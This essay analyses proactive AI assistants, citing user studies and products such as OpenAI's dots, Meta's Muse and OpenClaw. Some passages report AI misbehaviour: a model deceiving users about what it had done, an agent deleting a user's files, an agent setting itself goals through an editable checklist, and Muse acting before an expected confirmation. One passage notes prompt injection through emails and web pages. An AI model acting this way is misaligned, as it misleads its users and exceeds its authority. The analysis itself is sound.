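Most controlled studies of proactive assistants have involved programming, where results are easy to measure. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students each spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. They passed between 11.6% and 18% more test cases with the proactive versions. For two of these versions, 90% and 80% of users preferred them to ordinary chat. Only 47% preferred the third, which waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, offered five at a time instead of three, and gave the model less guidance about what to suggest. Even that version raised the students' scores, so a proactive assistant can improve people's results even when about half of them don't prefer it to ordinary chat.

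The ordinary assistant in this experiment couldn't see the students' code, while the proactive ones could. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from access to the code, which a company could also give to an assistant that waits for questions.

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers try one assistant that mostly waited for prompts and two that intervened, one of which also showed where in the code it was working. The programmers took about 35 seconds to make sense of each response from the assistant that waited and about 19 or 20 seconds with the others, but they didn't finish their tasks any faster with the assistants that intervened. They rated disruption on a seven-point scale at 1.56 for the assistant that waited, 4.61 for the plain proactive one, and 3.78 for the one that showed its position.

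Of 398 interventions in that study, people used 53%, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Participants said they were usually thinking hard when they stopped typing, though the assistants' timing was based partly on the assumption that programmers have attention to spare at those moments. The interventions worked better at natural breaks, such as when someone had just run the program.

Professionals reacted in much the same way at work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 developers for five days. When the assistant offered a review just after the developers recorded a finished set of changes, they opened it 52% of the time. When it offered further help just after they rejected one of its edits, they dismissed the offer 62% of the time, and one developer compared these offers to advertising. They dealt with unrequested suggestions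 in less than half the time they spent on requested ones, but more of the unrequested ones were ready-made changes they could apply directly. Two thirds said the assistant helped them finish faster, although only 27% called its suggestions reliable.

Writing seems to benefit less. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) compared proactive help with ordinary prompting among 11 engineers writing short stories. The writers felt able to express more, but most other measures showed no significant difference, and some writers complained about timing and control. One said that unrequested ideas about the story's theme felt like an invasion of territory. Still, the writers felt no less ownership of their stories. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to discard a suggestion they made no effort to request. If that is right, bad suggestions may do less harm than bad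 answers, at least when nobody has to check them for errors.

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants generally preferred questions to instructions because questions left them in control, but questions worked badly when a writer didn't know enough to answer. The buyer might have the same trouble if her assistant asked whether she wanted a check on the supplier's finances. If she didn't know of any reason for one, the assistant would learn very little from her "no".

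### Considerably worse at what?

Gwern expected people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, and these results suggest that the answer will vary by task, even for a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest precision in Chen and colleagues' test, at 0.947. If p is roughly that high, the buyer's numbers make unrequested research worth 4.68 to her, compared with 4.24 for asking first. Unrequested payments are worth −0.57. An unrequested email to a supplier is worth almost the same as asking first if a wrong one loses her 10.

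This probably makes the agent look better than it is, because precision measures only whether somebody owed the task. Across all 17 models, about one attempt in ten affected the wrong record, went to the wrong people or used the wrong channel. A question at the start ("Shall I pay this invoice?") wouldn't catch those mistakes, but showing the buyer the completed payment would. Reading it takes longer than answering yes or no, but even if that raised k from 0.5 to 2, the assistant would still have to be right 98% of the time before the buyer did better by not looking.

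Some decisions can also be safe even when average accuracy is low. The assistant might be almost certain about a monthly invoice for the usual amount and much less sure about everything else, so it could pay just that invoice unasked. It is hard to say whether current systems can tell safe cases from unsafe ones, because Chen and colleagues and Pei and colleagues scored the models' decisions and not their confidence. This matters a good deal for the market-pressure argument, because an assistant that can identify its safe guesses can take over payments one kind at a time, well before its average accuracy would justify trusting it with all of them.

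### What a real inbox adds

Researchers mostly use invented offices because, as Pasternak and colleagues point out, collecting months of someone's real documents raises privacy problems. Invented offices are also tidier than real ones. Every task in Chen and colleagues' simulation comes from a written request to the employee rather than to the model, and the model gets credit for finding the task by citing that request. Nobody sent a request for the buyer's overnight briefing, so a model could score perfectly on this test without ever preparing one on its own initiative.

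Every PROBE case also contains a problem, and every day in Chen and colleagues' test contains at least one task. Most messages in real inboxes need nothing. Suppose a detector catches 95% of real needs and wrongly flags 5% of the messages without one. If half of all messages contain a need, 95% of its alerts are right, but the same detector is right only 28% of the time it raises an alert if one message in fifty does. On the buyer's numbers, it should then ask before doing even the research, and most of its questions would be a nuisance.

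The tests also don't show how real users respond over time. Pei and colleagues reset the simulated world before each decision, so a model is never tested with a user who has grown tired of its reminders. Oh and colleagues run their simulation over a week or more, but with simulated users.

People differ in what they count as help. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants on phones, includes a grandmother who checks the Beijing weather at home every morning, and the assistant fails if it doesn't bring up the forecast. Another user gets a message from Bob with his new number. The test counts updating the contact as unjustified, however helpful it looks, because this user doesn't usually save contacts. The test's designers could write these habits into a profile, but an assistant on the market would have to learn its buyer's habits partly by doing things the buyer didn't want.

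## What the proactive products do

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's newest agent, ChatGPT Agent, did nothing until a user gave it a task. Isa Fulford, who helped build it, said so in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, and added that in future it should do things for people "without you having to even ask". Within about a year, several products were available that tried to do this: OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse and dots, Meta's Muse, and OpenClaw, an open-source program that anyone can run.

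The products differ most in the actions they can take. Pulse can only give its user something to read. Dots and Muse can send messages and spend money, usually after asking the user. OpenClaw can do almost anything its owner could do at a keyboard.

### Pulse

OpenAI released Pulse in September 2025, and it works much like the buyer's overnight briefing. Each night it does research based on the user's past chats, ChatGPT's memory of her and her feedback on earlier updates. It can also use her email and calendar if she connects them. The next day it shows her a small set of updates, such as a draft agenda for a meeting or restaurants for an upcoming trip.

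Pulse starts work on a schedule. The user can set its goal by telling it what to look into that night, in which case it is answering her request a few hours later. If she doesn't, it infers what she would like to know from her past conversations. A wrong guess does little harm, since she can skip the update.

When Pulse drafts an agenda, the user still has to send it, so Pulse is a tool by Karnofsky's test. It also fits Drexler's definition of a service, because each night's work has a fixed end and produces a specific result.

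When she marks an update as useful, she changes what Pulse chooses on later nights, after the update itself is gone. This should improve its guesses, but it is also a mild version of the problem with a detector that a company retrains on whatever brings customers back. A rating is probably a safer signal than a click because she gives it after reading, though an alarming update about a supplier might well get a good rating too.

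Pulse covers anything a user has discussed with ChatGPT but has room for only a few updates, so it might have to rank packaging prices against marathon training. It compares very different parts of the user's life, as a unified agent would. This breadth isn't alarming, because the comparison only decides what the user reads that morning.

### How dots find work

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations, and OpenAI describes it in *Introducing dots* as "built to handle everything". According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can message their dot in ChatGPT, by text, or in Slack or Teams, or talk to it on a voice call.

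The dot has its own computer, so it can keep working after the buyer closes her laptop, and it can write files or run code without touching her machine. It can also do a lot of work without changing anything outside the system. For example, it could build a website on its own computer, and nobody else would notice until it published the site.

A user normally starts by giving a dot a goal and setting limits on what it may do alone, according to *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026). The goal can be ongoing. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot assigned to watch an internet bill. If the price goes up, the dot tells the user and looks for a better deal. The dot shows some initiative by checking the bill without being asked each time, but it does so within a job its user has described.

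A dot's background research goes further, because the user hasn't described the job. OpenAI says that when the user isn't working with a dot, it "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the apps she has connected, which OpenAI calls proactive research (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Events can also start work. Reynar reports that at OpenAI, dots begin investigating as soon as a bug appears in Slack. Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

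OpenAI gives the dot read-only tools for proactive research. A read-only email tool can fetch messages but can't send them, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Karnofsky allowed that a tool AI could gather data in much the same way.

Reading also carries some risk, because a web page or an email can contain hidden instructions written for any AI that opens it. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. A dot with only read-only tools can't pay anyone, even if it follows such instructions. But it could still put a false claim in its findings, and the buyer might approve a payment because of it.

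### Where approval begins

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which record the user's preferences about a dot's actions, and a separate check before the dot acts. OpenAI also reserves some tasks for the user.

Suppose the buyer writes a rule that her dot may accept meetings with colleagues but must ask her before contacting a supplier. Overnight, the dot finds that a supplier has overcharged her and drafts a complaint, which the rule requires it to hold until she approves. If the dot misread the rule and tried to send the complaint, the separate check could still stop it. The check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the dot, because if a forged invoice looks genuine to both, neither will prevent the payment.

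Her employer may also have set limits. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user's settings determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it, but they can't override workspace policies or grant access that the app's provider has withheld. If the firm forbids AI to send external email, the buyer can't permit it. The firm is then the principal for some decisions, even though the dot works for her all day.

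OpenAI has demonstrated a dot that notices its user is working through dinner. Few people would think to request that, so noticing it is a clear case of initiative. Suggesting a meal, or even filling a basket without paying for it, is still initiative, because the user can ignore it. The question of approval arises when somebody has to pay. The other examples below also divide roughly into initiative and approval. The invoice example comes from OpenAI's account of an early tester's experience, and the television example comes from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026.

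| | What the dot can do unasked | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed dinner** | Notice that the user is still working, suggest a meal | Buying the meal |
| **Forgotten invoice** | Notice the omission, prepare the invoice | Sending it |
| **Television now $300 cheaper** | Spot the price drop, check the shop's price-match policy | Starting the refund request |
| **Website with a password** | Ask to sign in | Signing in with a saved login |

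The dot did nearly all the work on the invoice before asking for approval, so the user could check the amount and the recipient. This may also make approval too easy. Refusing a finished invoice means discarding work, and the user may not consider whether the client had agreed to pay next month.

Approving a login differs from other approvals because it gives the dot access to a website rather than permission for one action. When the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the website's address and approves a saved login. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. If the buyer approves a login to a supplier's website on Monday, her dot may be able to return on Thursday without asking again. What it may do there then depends on her rules and the separate check.

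OpenAI added this feature on 2 December 2026. OpenAI says the model never sees the user's passwords if she keeps them in the password manager 1Password. This protects the passwords but doesn't limit what the dot does with the account. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases still need her approval. Users in the United States can give it through a feature called Wallet.

OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that people can copy them into conversations. A supplier could then start a task by emailing the buyer's dot, even though the dot doesn't work for the supplier. Human secretaries get requests from people they don't work for every day, and mostly know whose to refuse.

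### What a tester saw dots do

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot called Kicker. According to the summary of his account in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Kicker declined a radio show invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped to fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. After limited testing, Newton was more impressed with dots than with the other agents he had tried.

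This is good evidence that a dot can work across several parts of a small business, but weaker evidence of initiative, because the radio show, the bookkeeper and the broker had each asked Newton for something, as people did in Chen and colleagues' simulated office. The forgotten invoice is a better example of noticing because nobody had asked for it, but it happened to one person and OpenAI selected it to promote the product.

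Declining the radio show was a small decision, but it affected someone outside the firm. A scheduling conflict is usually a good reason to say no, but Newton might have preferred to move the other appointment. Someone who saw only the finished reply couldn't tell whether he had approved it, had allowed refusals of that kind in advance, or had left the decision to the dot, and the dot's reach is different in each case.

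Users also depend on a dot's own account of what it has done. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. The company says that GPT-6 Astra, which runs dots, is much better aligned. If the company is wrong, a user could approve each step correctly and still have a false idea of what the dot has done overall.

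### How long a dot's goals last

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, learns how she likes to work, and makes progress on a goal between conversations. She can pause the dot at any time. So a dot carries over goals and unfinished work as well as facts from one conversation to the next, which is more than Drexler's bounded services need.

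Some of these goals have a natural end. OpenAI suggests that a dot could watch for flats that match a user's budget, a job that finishes when she moves. OpenAI also suggests an open-ended job, in which a dot helps her build a website and a launch video for a small business, then keeps looking for customers as the business grows.

This example comes close to the open-ended "grow my business" goal that would be evidence against Drexler. But looking for customers can be one narrow task that a dot repeats every week, and the dot in the example doesn't decide to spend the owner's savings on advertising or hold back money for next year. The example also comes from an announcement, and a year of one dot's records would be far more informative.

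A dot divides up its work in a way that looks more like Drexler's model. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an automated summary of an article in the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes a dot as one never-ending chat that starts separate chats in other OpenAI products to complete tasks and then reports on them. The separate chats resemble bounded services, but the dot itself is the coordinator that worried Ngo, since it has the broad knowledge and keeps the goal after each task ends.

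### Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, three weeks before dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that people message as they would a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp. A user shares a goal, Muse helps her make a plan, and then it "advances the work on its own". It keeps working after she closes the app and contacts her when something changes or it needs her approval.

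Much of Muse's initiative comes from memory, since it can make unrequested suggestions based on details a person has mentioned only once. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list, proposes a menu for her dinner party, and remembers her friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Of these actions, only sending the invitations commits her to hosting the party.

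All this requires a lot of access. According to Gear Live's *Meta's Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026), Muse asks for the user's inbox, calendar, payment card and smart-home accounts. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that both products can access emails, logins and calendars.

Muse also has its own computer in the cloud, a virtual machine that other people's agents can't reach. A second agent, called Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. In the buyer's case, Sentinel might let Muse look up train times, ask her before Muse emails a supplier, and block an attempt to send the firm's payroll to an unknown address.

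Drexler wrote that some parts of a system can exist to oppose others, and Sentinel is close to what he had in mind. It has no task of its own to finish, so it has less reason than Muse to treat a doubtful email as necessary. But the description of how Sentinel works comes from Meta, and we can't tell from it how often Sentinel's checks are right.

Users can grant read and write permissions separately, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The buyer could let Muse book trains for one trip and have the permission expire when she gets home. A permission that ends with the job suits a bounded service better than a login that lasts until the website ends the session.

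Meta executives told Axios they knew that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks for approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Gwern and Drexler would both have expected this, but they would disagree about whether a company will eventually let its product make purchases without asking each time.

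Meta has already made mistaken purchases less costly. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates single-use card numbers. Eligible purchases come with free returns and cover for loss or damage. Meta still has Muse ask before paying, but by Horvitz's rule, cheaper mistakes lower the accuracy Muse would need before it should pay without asking.

Negotiation is harder to combine with an approval gate. Meta says that Muse can negotiate on a user's behalf, for example to sell a car for more. If Muse needed approval for every message, the seller would do most of the negotiating herself. She could instead set a minimum price and let Muse handle the rest, but she might not think to mention other terms, such as that the buyer can't collect the car before Friday. Meta's announcement doesn't include any measurements of how well Muse does any of this.

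The most useful control may be the audit trail, which shows everything Muse has done and plans to do. If an assistant reordered its user's priorities without telling her, a complete and accurate list of its plans would let her notice and reverse the change, as long as she read it. Users can also tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned about them.

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was still trying to catch up with Muse in December 2026. Meta had also promised a version for later in the year that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. This would keep Meta from reading the user's data but wouldn't change what Muse could do with it.

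### OpenClaw

OpenClaw has the simplest design of these products and potentially the greatest reach. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it as free software, and it became popular in early 2026. It runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. A language model of the owner's choice selects its actions, which can include reading files, running commands and operating a browser.

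Its initiative comes from a timer, which OpenClaw's documentation calls a heartbeat:

1. A program running in the background wakes the model, by default every half hour.
2. The model reads a short checklist kept in a text file.
3. If something on the list needs attention, the model deals with it or sends the owner a message.
4. If nothing does, the model replies with a set phrase, and the program hides the reply.

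These products put a language model inside a daemon, the kind of background program that systems administrators use. The model still responds only when a timer calls it, though to the owner the assistant can seem to have been thinking about her all day.

An assistant that wakes every half hour wakes 48 times a day. If the model wrongly found something to do 2% of the time, it would send its owner an unnecessary message, or worse, take an unnecessary action, about once a day. An assistant that wakes this often therefore has to be very good at recognizing when there is nothing to do, and Pei and colleagues found that many models are not.

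ClawBeat notes that OpenClaw has traditionally kept its personality and memory in simple text files. The model's work ends after each wake-up, but the files remain, and the agent can edit them. For example, the agent might find at ten o'clock that a delivery is late and add a line to its checklist: "If there is no news by four, look for another supplier." At four it would read the line and start searching. Each wake-up would be short and bounded, but over those six hours the agent would have pursued a goal that its owner never gave it.

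The owner can open the text files and read that line, which is much easier than inspecting a preference that a company has trained into a model. OpenClaw gives outsiders unusually good evidence about persistence, as long as the agent writes down what it will act on.

OpenClaw's abilities depend on the access its owner gives it. Many owners gave it their email, calendar and files and let it run commands. Some set it up on a separate computer to limit the damage it could cause. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, drew wide attention with a post about an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from her Mac.

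An owner can tell the agent to ask before it deletes anything, but if that instruction is the only safeguard, the same model has to remember, interpret and obey it. Read-only tools and a separate checker such as Sentinel don't rely on the agent's model to follow an instruction. Owners of OpenClaw can add their own restrictions, and skilled ones do, but no company requires them to.

That may be one reason OpenClaw remained a tool for enthusiasts. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) reported in September that such agents were popular with programmers but not yet widely used. The idea spread further than the program. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, explained dots to his readers by comparing them with OpenClaw and Muse. Instinct, a startup whose agent people message for help with personal tasks, is seeking the same customers.

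### The products side by side

Pulse and OpenClaw both start work on a schedule, but an OpenClaw agent can wipe part of a disk, while Pulse can't send an email. Dots and Muse are much more like each other than like either of those two. Both accept long-running goals in many domains, act on needs that nobody has mentioned, and put a separate check between the agent and the outside world.

| | Pulse (as launched, September 2025) | Dots (December 2026) | Muse (as launched, September 2026) | OpenClaw (2026) |
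|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nightly clock | Requests, schedules, events and inferred needs | Requests, changes and inferred needs | Requests and a timer |
| **Goal source** | Inferred, or stated the night before | Stated, standing or inferred | Stated, standing or inferred | The owner's instructions and a checklist the agent can edit |
| **Reach** | Read-only | Read-only for background research, otherwise consequential | Consequential | Whatever the owner's access allows |
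| **What persists** | Memory and feedback | Preferences, goals, unfinished work and logins | Preferences, goals and plans | Text files, including tasks the agent sets itself |
| **Breadth** | Many domains, ranked for one day's reading | Many, through one coordinator | Many, through one agent | Many, depending on access |
| **What stands between a decision and an action** | The user, who takes every action | Custom Rules, a separate check and the user's approval | Sentinel and the user's approval | Whatever the owner sets up |

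## Whether customers or companies want the initiative

These products reached the market within about a year of each other. Customers may have wanted assistants that start work without being asked, the companies may have expected to gain from selling them, or each company may have feared being left behind. "Market pressure" can mean any of these, but the three explanations support different forecasts.

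I use *demand* to mean pressure from customers who ask for a feature, pay for it, or stay with products that have it. *Seller's gain* is what a company earns when people come back more often, connect more accounts, subscribe, or buy things through the assistant. *Rivalry* is the pressure on a company to launch something because its competitors have.

Customer demand, seller's gain or rivalry could each lead companies to launch agents. But the market-pressure argument also claims that agents will *replace* tools, which depends mainly on demand. Gwern's first two premises are about customers, who want outcomes and have little time. Seller's gain could make up for weak demand if somebody else, such as a shop, paid for the assistant and customers didn't mind having it. Rivalry can't make up for weak demand for long, because companies eventually stop copying each other's unprofitable products.

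Customers may also want an assistant to carry out tasks without wanting it to choose them. A customer might be happy to have her assistant book the train to Leeds but not want it to propose trips. Most evidence about demand concerns tasks that people chose themselves.

### The case OpenAI made

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, explained in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* why the company wanted Pulse, released in September 2025, to take the initiative. Simo wrote that chat requires people to give specific instructions and to know what AI can do, so most people had used only "a fraction of the intelligence available to them". Pulse was meant to help them even when they didn't think to ask or didn't know how.

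If Simo is right, customers may want initiative even though few request it, because people rarely request what they can't picture. But the same argument would justify any feature that nobody asked for. What people do after trying the feature is better evidence of whether they want it.

Simo also pointed out that wealthy people have always had assistants who anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. The comparison is some evidence of demand, because people who can afford this kind of help do pay for it. It is weaker evidence of demand for Pulse, which can't cook or clean. Simo's own examples of what she got from Pulse were information about emerging treatments for her health condition, painting techniques and weekend events for her family. She may value this information a great deal, but it doesn't reduce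 the 20 hours of household work.

Pulse also has difficulty helping people who don't know what to ask, because it bases its guesses partly on past chats, and someone who asks ChatGPT very little gives it little to work with. Connecting an email account and a calendar helps, and Simo expected each new source of data to make more actions possible. Each connection would also make it harder for a rival to win the customer, who would have to connect everything again elsewhere. A rise in connected accounts therefore wouldn't show whether the cause was customers wanting the help or OpenAI seeking to keep them.

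OpenAI's users had asked for more access and more action. Before ChatGPT Agent, the company had one agent, Deep Research, that read widely and wrote reports, and another, Operator, that clicked through websites. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, the team said that one of the biggest requests for Deep Research was access to sources behind paywalls. A colleague who analysed Operator's prompts found many that combined research with action, such as researching a trip and then booking it. OpenAI merged the agents partly for this reason. Isa Fulford also said that agents should in future act without being asked, but she was describing the team's own ambition.

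### Ten million people try Muse

Muse is the best public evidence of what ordinary customers do with a proactive assistant. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October 2026, six weeks after its launch, according to the Associated Press (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only eleven apps had done before (Mendes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*).

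These people weren't paying, though, because Muse is free unless a user wants heavier use or more advanced models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta also advertised it heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first weeks of October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). A free app with that much advertising will attract many people who are only curious.

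Return visits are harder to buy. Sensor Tower compared the share of Muse's American users who came back after installing the app with the average for three other AI apps.

| | Muse | Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| **Came back after 7 days** | 30% | 19% |
| **Came back after 14 days** | 23% | 16% |
| **14-day figure as a share of the 7-day figure** | 77% | 84% |

Muse did better at both points, although its lead fell from 11 percentage points to 7. The comparison may overstate Muse's advantage. Many of the keenest ChatGPT users installed that app years ago, so the people who install it now are probably less committed, while Muse was still attracting its first enthusiasts. On the other hand, Meta's advertising must have brought in plenty of people with no particular use for an agent. Two weeks is also a short time. The buyer might enjoy having tidy email at first but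 stop reading her assistant's suggestions by the second month.

Zuckerberg told analysts that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day. That would be 2.5 million people, the same as Sensor Tower's estimate for 16 October. *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), 东方财富网's Chinese account of the call, reports that he also said Muse's retention was more than twice what Threads, Meta's rival to X, had at the start. But Threads has since overtaken X in monthly users, so early retention doesn't seem to be a very reliable guide to what happens later.

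None of this measures demand for initiative separately. The nearest to a direct measure is the internal Meta data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. A few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people were using Muse in some way each week, and more than 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt. So roughly a million used it without prompting it that week. Some of them may have been reading its suggestions, and others may have been approving a purchase they had requested the week before. Some of the 3 million may also value the suggestions most, so a million is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of people who want initiative.

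Shopping is the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of its users shop with it, and the average order is over $200. In the first week, purchases exceeded expectations so much that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits. This is good evidence for Gwern's premise that people want outcomes, since many of them trusted a new product to complete a fairly expensive purchase. But it doesn't show whether the user or Muse first suggested the purchase. Someone who has wanted a pushchair for a month and asks Muse to find one is using an agent that takes hardly any initiative.

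### Who pays for the unrequested work

Paying customers are better evidence of demand than free accounts. In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX launched Grok Bot, an agent that does tasks such as drafting emails and processing invoices. By early October it had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Businesses were the fastest-growing group, and Musk said people were using it more each week.

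Grok Bot's revenue didn't cover enough of its cost. When a customer complained that his allowance had run out four days early, Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceX could also have rented that computing power to other AI companies, as it already rents or plans to rent about half of what it has. So customers clearly want Grok Bot at its current price, but we don't know how many would want it at a price that covered the computing. Like Muse's shoppers, they may also be paying mostly for tasks they assigned.

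OpenAI's price cut is harder to interpret. Dots were available to individuals only on the $100 monthly plan until 2 December 2026, when OpenAI added them to the $20 plan. Weak sales at $100 might explain the change, but Forlini notes that OpenAI often tries new features on its more expensive plans first, and the company attributes the change to cheaper computing. In OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, the newer model GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks. OpenAI had also begun sending some of the dots' work to smaller models in November.

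The first dot comes at no extra charge with the plans that include it, as TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) explains. A subscriber may want the dot, or may want everything else in the $20 plan and never open it. Growth in OpenAI's subscriptions therefore wouldn't show whether anyone would pay for initiative.

How a company charges also affects how much initiative it has reason to provide. Suppose a night of background research costs 30 cents in computing. That is $9 a month out of a $20 subscription, and the company earns nothing extra if the subscriber ignores the results. It would do better to research only what she is likely to read, or to wait for her to ask. Unrequested work might still pay for itself by keeping her subscribed.

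Meta's incentives are different because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. It already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and Zuckerberg expects the figure to be higher for Muse users as they shop more. If, for illustration, Meta wanted another $300 a year from each user and charged sellers 3%, each user would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse, or about $200 a week. Few people think of a $200 purchase every week on their own, so a company with this target would want its assistant to suggest some.

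Meta also intends to sell subscriptions and to let people link Muse to its other apps to personalise content and advertising, so it needn't depend on commissions. Still, assistants funded by commissions will probably make more suggestions than those funded by subscriptions, even if their customers want the same thing. If Muse turns out to make more suggestions than dots in a year or two, that won't by itself show that Muse's users like being prompted.

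Some companies lose money when agents do the shopping, so not all market pressure favours agents. Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, saying the agent didn't identify itself properly, and is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Retailers earn a good deal from people browsing their sites, so they have reason to resist even an agent that behaves perfectly. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects uptake among businesses to be uneven because some are wary of giving up their relationships with customers.

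### Not knowing what to ask for

M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger, thinks the new assistants are extremely powerful and that most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with them". In *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), he describes people who try one idea, often from a friend, and are left with little more than a demonstration. With so many possible requests, they may not make any. Siegler, like Simo, thinks the solution is for assistants to take the initiative. He credits the startup Instinct with recognising this early, because its agent messaged new users to tell them what it could do.

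But people may also not know what to do with a product because they have no use for it. Someone with a new drill and bare walls might welcome a suggestion about shelves, but someone who rents a furnished room needs neither the suggestion nor the drill. Reminders would bring both kinds of user back to an app for a while, which benefits the seller. If the suggestions helped people discover what they wanted, those people should start making more requests of their own and keep using the assistant when the suggestions became less frequent.

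Siegler's own experience is favourable. The agents he tests remind him to answer messages before a deadline and find related emails that he would have spent many minutes looking for and might never have found. Most of this is work he could do himself but tends to put off until it is too late. Initiative seems promising for such tasks, because someone avoiding a job is unlikely to ask for help with it. But Siegler isn't a typical customer, since he writes about these products and enjoys trying them.

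He also warns that people will turn off an assistant that interrupts too much or seems to know too much, though he thinks Muse and dots mostly avoid this. People may also be reluctant to give a company access to their email. Siegler was surprised that Google hadn't moved first, because it probably has many people's email and calendars already. This affects how to read the figures, because a person who refuses to connect her inbox to Muse may distrust Meta but still want the help, and might accept the same assistant from Google.

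People can also ask for an AI to have more independence than they want it to use. Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, allowed Muse to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without prompting it each time. EconoTimes reports that Muse then arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from his building, although Robb had expected to confirm this first. Meta's review found no breach of its privacy controls. Robb wanted to stop approving routine replies, but he still cared who came to his home. If Meta counted the users who turn off confirmations, it would include him among the customers who had asked for more autonomy.

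### Following Muse

Grok Bot, Muse and dots came out within two months of one another, which suggests rivalry. By late October, Siegler was also writing about Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's planned assistant, Duet. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Muse's success convinced the industry that proactive personal agents were the next step. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) describes dots as a bet that OpenAI can turn its lead among consumers into success with agents.

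Yet OpenAI is very unlikely to have decided to build dots because of Muse. The products launched three weeks apart, and Zuckerberg says Muse took about eight months to go from a whiteboard to a finished product. Fulford and Simo had also described OpenAI's ambition in the summer and autumn of 2025, about a year before Muse came out. Rivalry may still have affected when OpenAI launched dots and how quickly it cut the price.

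A company can also have good reason to match its rivals while doubting that customers want the product. It should build an assistant if the expected loss from not having one is greater than the cost of building it. Suppose an assistant costs $1 billion, and not having one would lose the company $10 billion if customers turned out to want it. Building it then makes sense if the chance that they will is more than 10%. Five companies might therefore all launch assistants while each believed that the product would probably fail. Without rivals, the potential loss would be much smaller, because a company could wait to see what customers wanted and lose only the profits from the delay.

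This weakens the launches as evidence of demand, but rivalry can still help create demand. Once five companies have spent money on proactive assistants, people who would never have asked for one find it already installed in an app they use, and some of them will like it. Rivalry can't make people keep using an assistant that wastes their time, though.

### Separating push from pull

I think customers want agents that carry out tasks, while the push for initiative comes mostly from companies. People asked Operator to book their trips, they let Muse spend $200 at a time, and some pay for Grok Bot. The arguments for initiative come mainly from people who sell it or write about it, and the usage figures don't separate the products' suggestions from users' requests.

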